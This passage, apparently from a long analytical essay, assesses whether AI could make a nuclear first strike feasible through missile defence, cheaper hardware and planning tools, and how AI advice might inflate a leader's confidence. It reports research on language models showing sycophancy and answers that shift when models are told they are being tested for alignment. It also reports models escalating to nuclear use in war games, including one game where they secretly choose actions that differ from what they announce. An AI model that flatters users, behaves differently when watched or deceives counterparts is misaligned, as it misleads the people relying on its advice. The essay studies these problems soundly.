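AI could also help the defenders of these networks find flaws before an enemy does. Nobody outside the governments involved can say which side would gain more, so cyberattack is the hardest part of a disarming strike to assess.

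### Shooting down what is left

A modern long-range missile burns its engines for less than three minutes and then releases its warheads. They coast through space for 30 to 45 minutes and re-enter the atmosphere about 30 seconds before impact. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* describes how hard it is to intercept them at each stage. The missile is easy to see while its engines burn, but an interceptor has to be close by to catch it. During re-entry only seconds remain, so each battery of interceptors can protect only a small area.

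The defence has the most time while warheads coast through space, but decoys also work best there. With no air to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Sensors have to tell them apart by small differences in their radar and heat signatures, a task known as discrimination. AI is good at this sorting if it can learn from enough examples. But the enemy keeps its decoys secret, and could alter its missile tests to mislead any software that learns from them.

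A laser might provide better evidence. Pimpale describes a method that American researchers studied in the 1980s, in which a laser pulse boils a little material off the surface of each object. The escaping vapour pushes a light decoy off its path but hardly moves a warhead. Such lasers are still a proposal. War on the Rocks describes telling warheads from decoys as an unsolved problem and notes that American tests have not included realistic decoys.

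#### Why a few survivors are different

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts the chance that a single interceptor destroys a warhead at 55%. The table shows the chance that no warhead gets through if the defenders fire the same number of interceptors at every object they see and each shot succeeds or fails independently.

| Warheads arriving | No decoys | One convincing decoy per warhead | Three per warhead |
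|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 81% | 32% |
| 10 | 66% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 1% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five warheads and no decoys, the defenders can fire eight interceptors at each. With 20 warheads they can fire only two at each, and with 100 they run out. Because of this effect, called saturation, a defence that is hopeless against a full arsenal might work well against what remains after a first strike. If a defence could reliably stop everything fired by three surviving launchers, the attacker's chance of success in the previous section's example of 300 targets would rise from 5% to about 65%.

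The table's assumptions favour the defence. The real tests have been few and scripted, so 55% may be too high, and a fault common to all the interceptors would make the extra shots useless. Many warheads can also survive together. A truck carries one missile, but a Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, so a first strike that missed one submarine would leave enough warheads to defeat the present American system.

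A leaky defence might still tempt a leader to strike first if they think losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Most academic theorists doubt this difference matters much, according to Winter-Levy, but American governments have long pursued "damage limitation", which assumes that it does. In the decision rule, a defence that cut the expected loss $L$ from 1000 to 200 would lower the strike threshold from 99.0% to 95.2%.

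#### Golden Dome

The order that launched Golden Dome called for protection against every kind of missile attack, including those by Russia and China. The first stage, due by 2028, is much narrower. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it would mostly use existing equipment to deter a limited attack by a "rogue nation" or a "decapitation" strike on America's leaders. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that a second stage, planned for 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons.

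Protecting America's leaders strengthens its second strike, because they would order it. But interceptors that can stop a small surprise attack could also stop a small retaliation, so Russia and China have reason to worry about even a modest defense.

Guetlein expects the programme to cost about $185 billion through 2035. Congress had provided roughly $22.9 billion of that by April 2026. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for American lawmakers, put the cost of a system that fully met the original order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The CBO had to assume a design because the government has published few details. Even that system would let some missiles through in a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to the CBO findings reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

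Most of the money would go on interceptors in orbit, which could attack a missile before it released its warheads and decoys. An interceptor in low orbit circles the earth in about an hour and a half, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to reach a given missile in time. The CBO's design has 7,800 interceptors but could engage only ten targets at once, or one for every 780 interceptors, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*.

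Guetlein told Congress in April that these interceptors might not make it into the final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). Twelve firms won contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to build prototypes, and tests in orbit are due by 2028. The Pentagon has since dropped several firms, including SpaceX, from parts of the competition after disappointing early results, according to The Insider, a Russian news site citing Bloomberg.

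### Would a large AI lead change the answer?

Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has kept disarming strikes out of reach. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the intellectual work in engineering: design, analysis, software and paperwork. This work accounts for much of the cost of aerospace hardware, so even without better robots, the country with the best AI could build military hardware for perhaps a tenth of today's price while its rivals' costs stayed the same. It could then afford satellites and underwater drones to hunt for hidden launchers and submarines, along with tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to shoot down missiles from any it missed.

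The last step concerns the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A state that spends $100 million on 100 extra missiles forces its rival to spend $1 billion on interceptors, so the missile builder has the advantage. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, stopping those missiles costs only $10 million, and building more missiles no longer restores deterrence. The leading country could then achieve "nuclear primacy", the ability to disarm a rival without retaliation. Pimpale thinks this would give it enormous bargaining power even if it never attacked.

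#### Do the prices fall far enough?

The example depends on a hundredfold fall in the price of an interceptor, but Pimpale forecasts roughly a tenfold fall in military hardware costs. That would cut the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

Even a tenfold cost reduction would be hard to achieve. Pimpale examined the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28% to 48% of their spending, and sales and administration another 21% to 22%. If AI eliminated all of those costs, making and launching rockets would still cost 31% to 51% of the current total, so total costs would fall only two- or threefold.

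Pimpale answers that the remaining costs also include office work, both inside the company and at its suppliers. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference is the cost of research and testing, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales. Savings could therefore build up along the supply chain. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) also supports Pimpale on one point, since cheaper interceptors would reduce the largest part of the cost.

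The example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. If the missile releases five warheads and five convincing decoys, and the defender needs four interceptors for each object, stopping the missile takes 40 interceptors. At $100,000 each, they cost $4 million, which is again more than the missile costs.

Attacking the missile before it releases anything avoids this problem, but most interceptors in orbit will be too far away to reach it. Pimpale's longer essay assumes that each missile in a salvo from one place requires 10,000 interceptors in orbit, at about $200,000 each including launch, so every missile added to the salvo requires another $2 billion of interceptors. At the same price, the CBO's figure of 780 interceptors per missile would cost $156 million. A missile that can survive a first strike costs more than $1 million, because its owner also has to pay for the submarine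 or truck that hides it, but the cost ratio still seems to favour the side that retaliates.

In Pimpale's argument, such a defence would only have to stop the missiles left after a first strike, not a whole arsenal. He estimates that 100,000 orbiting interceptors, enough for a salvo of ten missiles, might cost $20 billion, or $200,000 each. The CBO's figures work out to about $90 million for each of its 7,800 interceptors, 450 times as much. The CBO's figure appears to include maintaining the constellation for 20 years, which makes the comparison a little unfair. But even if every one of Pimpale's interceptors had to be replaced four times, the CBO's cost per interceptor would still be about 90 times his.

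Launch accounts for half of the $20 billion, based on Pimpale's figure of $100 per kilogram. At today's price of about $1,600 per kilogram, launch would cost $160 billion instead of $10 billion. He expects launches to become cheaper through reusable rockets, which do not depend on an AI lead.

#### Building and testing

Each interceptor would weigh about a tonne, so putting 100,000 into orbit with a rocket that could lift 100 tonnes would take 1,000 flights, nearly one a day for three years. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to $3 million, but each now sits in a $21 million silo, and most of that money goes on labour and materials that AI would not make much cheaper. The combined price would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold, unless several interceptors shared a silo.

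Testing also limits how much AI can speed up development. If design takes 60% of a project's time and physical tests take 40%, even instant design would make the project only two and a half times faster. Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually hold AI back, and that mass production relies on practical knowledge engineers have never written down. He allows three to five years to build the defences, which seems optimistic for machines nobody has yet tested in orbit.

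#### Would the rival stand still?

Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that a threatened state would wait to be disarmed. It could see a huge interceptor system going up and respond with more missiles and decoys, and it would not need equally good AI to do so. Other weapons could avoid the defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles to a coastal target. (Pimpale takes this threat less seriously, because sonar and ordinary torpedoes might stop Poseidon near the coast.)

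Pimpale again expects the country with better AI to adapt faster. This is plausible when adapting means changing software, such as updating a program to recognise a new decoy, but less convincing when it means building another 10,000 interceptors.

Winter-Levy also expects armed forces to adopt AI more slowly than it improves, because they would have to test new systems, rewrite their plans and persuade leaders to rely on an operation that nobody could rehearse. But slow adoption would also hold back the victim. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, that the first of America's new missile submarines takes about 11 years to build and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They knew of no AI breakthrough that had undermined American military superiority,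 but they thought AI might find weaknesses faster than such programmes could fix them. They suggest preparing several very different ways to retaliate, but admit that this could start an arms race.

To make his case, Pimpale would have to show that AI can make finished, tested hardware cheaper and that the hardware works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The Golden Dome prototypes may provide some of the first evidence. Lalwani and Winter-Levy would have to show that cheap countermeasures keep working against AI that learns from them, and that threatened states would notice the danger in time. For now, they have the stronger case on missile defence, where the physical obstacles are large and visible. Their case is weaker on cyberattack, where a state might not know it had become vulnerable.

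### If AI advances very fast

Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage with how quickly threatened states adapt. If AI went from below human ability to far above it within months, the advantage might come before those states could adapt, opening a "window of vulnerability". Slow adaptation can also open one. The Soviet navy, for example, was slow to make its submarines quieter, though the resulting window was never wide enough for a disarming strike.

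Very fast progress would affect software first. A state could, without its rival noticing, start using better software to search the satellite pictures it already collects or to look for flaws in the rival's networks. Interceptors would still take years to build and launch. A sudden opportunity to strike first would therefore most likely arise when the attacker had far better intelligence and cyber tools but the same missile defence as before. The attacker would have to destroy or cut off almost every weapon, because it could stop only a handful of warheads in flight. Delaney expects that even an early superintelligence might leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

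Pimpale's full plan would work only if the AI lead lasted through years of construction, or if AI could speed up factories and launches as well as design. Lalwani accepts that a very fast advance could change her conclusions. Even so, an attacker with a brief advantage would have little time to test whether its new tools worked, and testing them would give its rival time to adapt.

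## Could AI make an attack look surer than it is?

A leader decides whether to strike based on how likely success seems, and AI can make it seem likelier without improving any weapon. An attacker can test a missile, practise tracking its own submarines and run a mock cyberattack on a copy of the enemy's network, but it cannot try all of these together against the real enemy, whose reaction partly determines the outcome. Without a full trial to correct it, the leader's estimate can be far from the true chance of success.

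### An attack nobody can rehearse

Engineers usually learn how reliable something is by running it many times. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance that it works in all of $n$ independent trials is $p^n$. For a success rate of 99.0%, the strike threshold in the base case, that chance drops below 5% only after about 300 trials. A leader who wanted the usual 95% statistical confidence that an attack would clear the threshold would need to see about 300 complete first strikes succeed in a row, but there are none to observe.

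Testing the parts separately has limited value because it doesn't show whether several would fail on the same day. The evidence can also become outdated, because the other side can change its patrol routes, radio codes and hiding places between the assessment and the attack. Conventional wars offer some practice at finding missile launchers, but the opponents in those wars may not be guarding their last means of survival.

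Planners fill the gap with simulations, and AI can make these cheaper, more detailed and far more numerous. Planners can then mistake the volume of results for experience. If a million simulated strikes share one wrong assumption about how the enemy sends its launch orders, they are no better as evidence than a single simulation with the same mistake.

### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

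*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* presents a three-stage model, and its first two stages are the early hype and later distrust that Horowitz expects of new military technology. He calls the first stage the "automation bias period". Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over better evidence or one's own judgement, so users in this period stop looking for mistakes. In 2003, for example, Patriot missile crews fired on their own side because they had false confidence in the software that distinguished friend from foe.

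In the "trust gap period" that follows, the technology keeps improving, but people's confidence in it lags behind. At the start of the American Civil War, breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, yet leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew, which probably hurt the army's performance. As people gain experience with a technology, they eventually reach the "calibrated period", when their expectations roughly match what it can do.

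Horowitz calls the model notional, and some technologies don't follow it. DVD players improved steadily without a wave of hype, and an early accident can set back the adoption of a technology that was doing well. He thinks the risk to strategic stability is greatest in the first period, partly because armed forces might believe that AI gives them a surveillance advantage and take more chances in a crisis.

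Under the model, people learn how far to trust AI through experience, but nobody will gain any experience of disarming a nuclear state. Users might come to trust software that recognises vehicles in satellite pictures through years of conventional use, then extend that trust to a first strike, a task on which it has no record. They could remain overconfident about the whole attack after they have stopped being overconfident about each of its parts.

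### What the experiments found

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the best-known experiment on automation bias, in which the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and the others had only their instruments. The students without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that the aid failed to flag (errors of omission) and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and instruments that were always right (errors of commission).

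Another experiment, *Automation*, compared people's performance on the same events with and without an aid. It traced the errors of omission to the aid itself rather than to general complacency. It also found that people with the aid did modestly better on events where the aid made no error. That trade-off might be good in most jobs, but it is a poor one for a disarming strike, where missing a single submarine can decide the outcome.

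Watching gauges is also very different from judging a war plan. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment closer to that task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants completed an identification task in a national security setting, with help from a human or an AI that the researchers described as more or less competent. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, and it levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. A head of government who has used a chatbot for a year or two may well belong to the middle group.

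Officers might do better than political leaders. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group better calibrated and less prone to automation bias. It concludes that training can reduce the problem. It also warns that senior commanders' decisions about how an organisation will use AI can cause trouble even if no individual operator trusts the machine too much.

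These experiments undermine the assumption that a person who reads a machine's output will reliably catch its mistakes. They do not show that a leader would believe a computer's forecast of a successful nuclear attack, and other research suggests that people grow more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise.

### How the error gets in

If a military staff used AI to estimate the chance that a disarming strike would work, the training data would be an early source of error. Horowitz points out that software for detecting a nuclear attack would have to be trained on simulated data, because there is no large record of real attacks. The same is true of software that predicts the result of a first strike. Simulated data reflects the assumptions of whoever made it. If the designers assume that the enemy needs 20 minutes to order a launch, the program will learn this as fact. When its forecast later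 agrees with the planners' own estimate, they may take the agreement as confirmation, although both rest on the same guess.

Deception can distort an attacker's estimate of its chances as well as protect the defender's weapons. If a country has 20 secret launchers, its rival is much less likely to succeed in disarming it, but the rival's estimate doesn't change. The launchers would let the country retaliate, but they wouldn't deter the attack. A defender therefore benefits from letting its rival know that it is hiding something, but not where. Hackers could also distort the attacker's estimate by tampering with its software or feeding its sensors false signals.

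#### False precision

Recognition software often gives a confidence level with its answer, and a planning program could likewise put the chance of success at, say, 99.5%. Such a figure normally holds only if the program's picture of the enemy is right. Say the leader sees a 5% chance that the picture is badly wrong, in which case the attack has only a 60% chance of working. The overall chance is then

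$$0.95 \times 99.5\% + 0.05 \times 60\% \approx 97.5\%,$$

which is below the 99.0% threshold. The decision turns on a quantity that the simulation cannot supply, namely the chance that the simulation itself is wrong, and a neat decimal makes that quantity easier to forget.

#### Advice that pleases

A language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write answers, may give users the answers they want to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites earlier findings that models adjust their answers to a user's beliefs, and that their explanations can leave out the cue that changed the answer. A leader might therefore read the reasoning carefully and still miss the slant. Human advisers flatter too, especially around autocrats, but a leader may expect it less from a machine.

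Chupilkin's own experiment shows that small changes to a prompt can change a model's advice about war. He asked 20 current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to act as a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war. Each prompt described five factors as low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The models rated their willingness to attack from 0 to 100 for all 32 combinations, ten times each. He then repeated the experiment with one added sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values.

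Adding that sentence, with the facts of the war unchanged, cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The most influential fact also changed, from the probability of success (for 17 of the 20 models) to civilian deaths (for 12 of the 20).

This is strong evidence that models react to cues, but not quite evidence of flattery, because the sentence announced a test without indicating what the leader wanted. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a cue closer to a leader's wishes. It added sentences to crisis scenarios saying that the threat was existential and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. Three of the eight models then chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use significantly more often: DeepSeek by 8.3 percentage points, GPT by 4.2 and GLM by 4.1. The other five did not change significantly.

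The two cues always appeared together, so the rise could reflect pressure to agree or simply a more serious threat. A direct test would tell a model what its leader hoped to hear and then ask for the odds of success, but neither experiment did this. So far, most of the evidence that AI would flatter a leader's war plan comes from its behaviour on other subjects.

A staff can also get the answer it wants by asking a model the same question repeatedly. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends attack in one run out of ten, a staff that tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one such recommendation to show its leader. The answer can also depend on the language used. *Don't Want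 Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

### What a wrong estimate costs

In the base case of the decision rule, a leader attacks if he is 99.5% sure of success, expecting an average gain of about 5. His actual average gain depends on the true chance of success.

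| True chance of success | Average result he expects | True average result |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | +5 | +5 |
| 98% | +5 | −10 |
| 90% | +5 | −91 |
| 60% | +5 | −394 |

In the last row, his attack has a 40% chance of provoking retaliation, though he thinks he has almost eliminated that risk. The −394 includes only his own side's losses, because the rule doesn't count harm to the people he attacks.

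The threshold for attacking is so high that most overconfidence would not change a leader's decision. If an adviser overstated a 60% chance of success as 90%, the leader would still hold back. Overstating 98% as 99.5% is a much smaller error, but it would start a war. The dangerous errors are therefore in the last few percentage points, where evidence is scarcest.

Cruder errors become dangerous when a leader fears waiting. If he expects to lose 500 by waiting, he needs only a 49.5% chance of success to justify attacking. An estimate of 60% would then be enough to make him attack, even if the true chance were 20%. He would take an average loss of 798 to avoid a loss of 500.

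### Simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early study of this kind, which Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024. They tested five models in games where AI players ran eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each player chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. Each game began with either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases the escalation ended in nuclear use.

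Those models are now long out of date. The AI players also reacted to one another in invented countries, with no human leader to accept or reject their advice. The study is therefore better evidence of how models provoke one another than of how a president would respond to a model's memo.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) added the missing comparison with people by having models and national security experts play the same game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed considerably when the scenario did. According to Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, the models also failed to respond to differences between opponents. That would be a serious fault in an adviser on deterrence, who has to judge which enemy would retaliate. But the game offered no nuclear options, so it cannot show how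 readily the models would have recommended a first strike.

#### Payne's nuclear game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

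At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because a game rule randomly turned some actions into more extreme ones. No model chose any of the eight available concessions.

The rules made much of this likely. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Threats against cities earned their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. The game treated all-out nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn, so a player who launched alone could win before the other replied. This scoring removed most of the loss from retaliation, while a concession usually meant losing territory.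 The models never received the numerical values of the actions, but they did receive the changes in the territorial balance.

In one scenario that went further, both players were told that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate", while hesitation meant annihilation. This was the scenario in which Gemini chose all-out war. Its choice shows what a model may do when told that a first strike works, but not whether the model would have reached that conclusion from the evidence.

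Comparisons between games with the same scoring are more informative. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. It won none of the open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. A model that seems cautious in one test may therefore give quite different advice when the prompt suggests that waiting means losing. The games with deadlines also had different stories, though, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

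The forecasts are perhaps the most relevant result for a leader weighing an attack. Payne's scale assigned each action a value up to 1000, and Claude's predictions came within 50 points of the opponent's real move about two-thirds of the time. In 6% of cases, however, Claude underestimated the move by 200 points or more. In one game, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude's good average record had concealed the risk that its opponent would behave differently when about to lose, which is the position a first strike would put its victim in.

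#### The benchmark

Jensen and colleagues instead asked models single questions about real countries. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models produced about 380,000 answers. In one scenario, conventional attacks have already destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model must recommend one of three options: avoid escalating the conflict, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.

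The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers to the escalation questions. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The country they were advising affected their answers more than the wording did. On average, the models picked a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% of the time when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

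GPT-5.2 appeared in both studies, so the contrast with Payne's 95% is striking. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, which gave players many chances to use a weapon, but that explains only part of the difference. Even a 2% chance on every turn would lead a single player to use nuclear weapons in only about 28% of games. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the rules, the stories and the presence of an escalating opponent. Each rate therefore reflects the design of the test as well as any warlike tendency in the model.

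The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show that the models are more aggressive than human advisers. Its fixed choices also leave out private talks and requests for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time. The benchmark gives firmer evidence that AI advice can be unreliable, because a recommendation can depend on which model the staff use and can change from one run to the next.

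Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues asked a model to estimate whether a disarming attack would succeed. Their results therefore bear on the actions a model might recommend, and only indirectly on the estimated chance of success, which matters most in the decision rule.

### Who makes the decision?

The usual reply to such experiments is that no government will let a machine decide on nuclear war, and there is good evidence for this. Seven of the nine nuclear states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024. Horowitz adds that armed forces have their own reasons to keep control of their most destructive weapons, and Payne himself says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

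These promises cover who gives the order, but not where the estimate comes from. One program might identify the enemy's launchers, another combine the sightings, a third simulate the strike, and a language model summarize the results in a page for the leader. The leader could then decide freely and still rely on a 99.5% estimate that no human had worked out. Military planners usually offer a leader several courses of action, so software could also influence the decision by leaving one out.

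Armed forces already use these models for other work. Jensen and colleagues cite the American defence department's announcement of its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025, and a Washington Post report from March 2026 that Anthropic's Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran. Neither example involved nuclear decisions, but staff who rely on a tool every day may still use it in a nuclear crisis.

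The influence of such advice still has limits. A leader considering a first strike would probably also hear from generals, intelligence chiefs and allies, some of whom would distrust the software or oppose the war for reasons unrelated to its odds of success. These advisers provide much less protection if they have all read the same summary.

### Honest advice

AI could also show a leader that an attack would fail. Wohlstetter noted optimism in old military forecasts, so a tool that searched hard for mistakes would probably lower most estimates of success. It could list the launchers nobody had seen for a week, the orders that might still get through, and the assumptions that every simulation shared. A leader in the base case who learned that his estimate should be 60%, not 99.5%, would call off the attack.

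Chupilkin's results give some support to this hope. Even without the sentence about testing, the models were mostly reluctant to start a war, especially one likely to fail. A model given an accurate estimate would probably advise against a doubtful attack. Because its advice would depend on the estimate, though, a model given an inflated one would carry the error into its recommendation.

A determined leader can also ignore a discouraging analysis or commission another. And accurate analysis helps keep the peace only if the attack's true prospects are poor. An accurate study of a first strike against Russia should show many ways it could fail, but a study of a strike on a small arsenal in a small country might show that earlier planners had been too cautious.

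## Why does it matter who the leader is?

Suppose an AI planning tool raises the estimated chance that a disarming strike will work from 85% to 95%, and the estimate is right. The leader in the base case values victory at 10 and puts the loss from retaliation at 1000. His average result from attacking at 95% is 9.5 − 50 = −40.5, so he holds back. A second leader faces the same enemy and would lose the same cities, but he gives that loss a tenth of the weight, so his $L$ is 100. His strike threshold is 100/110, or 90.9%, compared with 99.0% for the first leader. When the estimate rises from 85% to 95%, his average result from attacking rises from −6.5 to 9.5 − 5 = +4.5, so he attacks instead of waiting.

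### Four kinds of aggressive leader

An expansionist leader may fear retaliation as much as anyone but want the prize far more, which can give him the same threshold as a leader who cares less about losses. If his $W$ is 100 and his $L$ is 1000, his threshold is 1000/1100, or 90.9%.

An overconfident leader can have the ordinary threshold of 99.0% but misread the evidence. If he mistakes odds of 10 to 1 for odds of 100 to 1, he attacks when the evidence supports a chance of only 90.9%. Outsiders would find it hard to tell him from the expansionist. The difference matters to anyone trying to deter him, because better evidence might change his mind, whereas the expansionist may already be reading the evidence correctly.

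Another kind of leader gambles to stay in power. A dictator who expects a coup if nothing changes may lose his freedom or his life by waiting, even if his country would be safe. If he values waiting at −100, his threshold for striking drops to 900/1010, or 89.1%, and it drops further as his position at home gets worse.

A leader who no longer expects to survive is the hardest to deter. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, doubts that retaliation would deter a narcissistic leader with a painful terminal illness. If he cared only about himself, his $L$ would be close to zero, and almost any chance of success would be enough to tempt him to strike. But most people care about somebody else, and seriously ill leaders have controlled nuclear weapons without using them. Yuri Andropov led the Soviet Union while on dialysis in 1983, a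 very tense year, and François Mitterrand had cancer throughout his 14 years as president of France.

Adolf Hitler is a more worrying example. In March 1945, with the war lost, he ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and railways. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and many local officials largely failed to carry out the order.

### Research on leaders and war

The political scientist Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of government start international conflicts. In some dictatorships, party officials or military officers can punish a leader for a foolish war. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) found that civilian dictatorships of this kind were no more likely overall to start conflicts than democracies. Military juntas are more warlike, because the officers who hold the leader to account are more willing than civilian officials to use force. In a personalist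 dictatorship, where one person controls appointments and the security services, nobody can reliably restrain the leader. The struggle for power in such regimes also tends to favour people comfortable with violence.

Weeks argues in *Dictators at War and Peace* that some autocrats can survive all but the most serious military defeats. In a conventional war, such a leader's own $L$ may therefore be much smaller than his country's. This difference matters less in a nuclear war, because he might not survive a defeat that serious.

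Most of the conflicts in such data are small. Some of the pattern may also arise because countries with threatened borders are more likely to come under military rule, and these countries would have more disputes whoever governed them.

In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis studied the earlier lives of more than 2,000 leaders from 1875 to 2004. Former rebels and leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were among the most likely to start conflicts. Those without combat experience were perhaps more willing to fight because they had learned how to use force but had not experienced its consequences. Former rebels had already risked their lives and succeeded, which may have made them more willing to take risks again.

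Dominic Johnson argued in *Overconfidence and War* (2004) that overconfidence survived in human evolution because it helped people bluff rivals and attract allies. In the war games that McDermott describes, the players who most overrated their chances were the most likely to attack, and the tendency was stronger among men. Players in a laboratory have little to lose, but the result fits the decision rule.

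Three other biases could affect a decision to strike first. The planning fallacy leads people to underestimate how long their own projects will take and what they will cost. The illusion of validity makes them too sure of a prediction when the evidence forms a neat story. In a study by Scott Plous, people rated a nuclear war that grew out of a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union as more likely than a nuclear war from any cause, even though the second includes the first. A language model can write a neat story about any plan in seconds. The prominence effect leads people to put their own side's safety above everything else, so a leader can justify enormous harm to others by calling the attack defensive.

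Everyone has these biases. McDermott thinks personalist leaders are more exposed to them because they choose advisers for loyalty, and because they learned to trust their instincts from the gambles that brought them to power.

None of this research can measure how much more likely such a leader is to launch a nuclear first strike, because there are no cases to study.

### Three attacks that went wrong

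On 22 September 1980 Iraqi aircraft bombed Iran's airfields. Saddam Hussein was copying Israel, which had destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967. Most of the Iranian aircraft survived in hardened shelters, and Iran was bombing Iraq within a day. Saddam had also assumed that purges after Iran's revolution had left its army too weak to fight, and that Iran's Arab minority would side with him. He planned for the war to last weeks, but it lasted almost eight years.

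When Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, he had correctly forecast the battle, which took about two days, but misjudged what would follow. A week before the invasion, he had told the American ambassador that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. The American-led coalition drove his army out of Kuwait the following February, and about 150 Americans died in action. He stayed in power for another 12 years, much as we would expect from Weeks's argument.

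According to McDermott, Vladimir Putin expected the war he launched against Ukraine in February 2022 to be over in three days. It was still going on more than three years later. He had underestimated the Ukrainians' will to fight and overestimated Russia's planning and technology. His advisers may have been too afraid to correct him. Three days before the invasion, he humiliated the head of his foreign intelligence service on television for hesitating over an answer. American officials also underestimated Ukraine, so dictators were not the only leaders with bad information. Putin was right that NATO would not send its own forces to fight him.

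The worst errors in all three cases were about what people would do. AI is good at counting aircraft and tanks, but there is far less data on the will to fight, and much of it appears only after the war has started. A tool that improved estimates of equipment but not of the will to fight might have made Saddam or Putin more confident without making him more accurate.

Three failed attacks cannot show how often leaders misjudge their chances, because nobody studies successful attacks as cases of misjudgement. The victims also had no nuclear weapons. If failure is only twice as bad as victory is good, attacking looks worthwhile once the chance of success exceeds 67%, and a leader can conclude that it does from a much rougher estimate than a nuclear first strike would require.

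### What an autocrat's software learns

Democratic governments learn from elections, newspapers and protests when a policy is failing. Autocrats suppress these signals and then have trouble finding out what is going on. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that machine learning appeals to autocrats because it seems to reveal what people think without the risks of open debate, but that it learns from people who know they are being watched. These people act loyal, so the software detects loyalty. The ruler then continues with a policy that most of them may hate, and the next round of data has the same fault.

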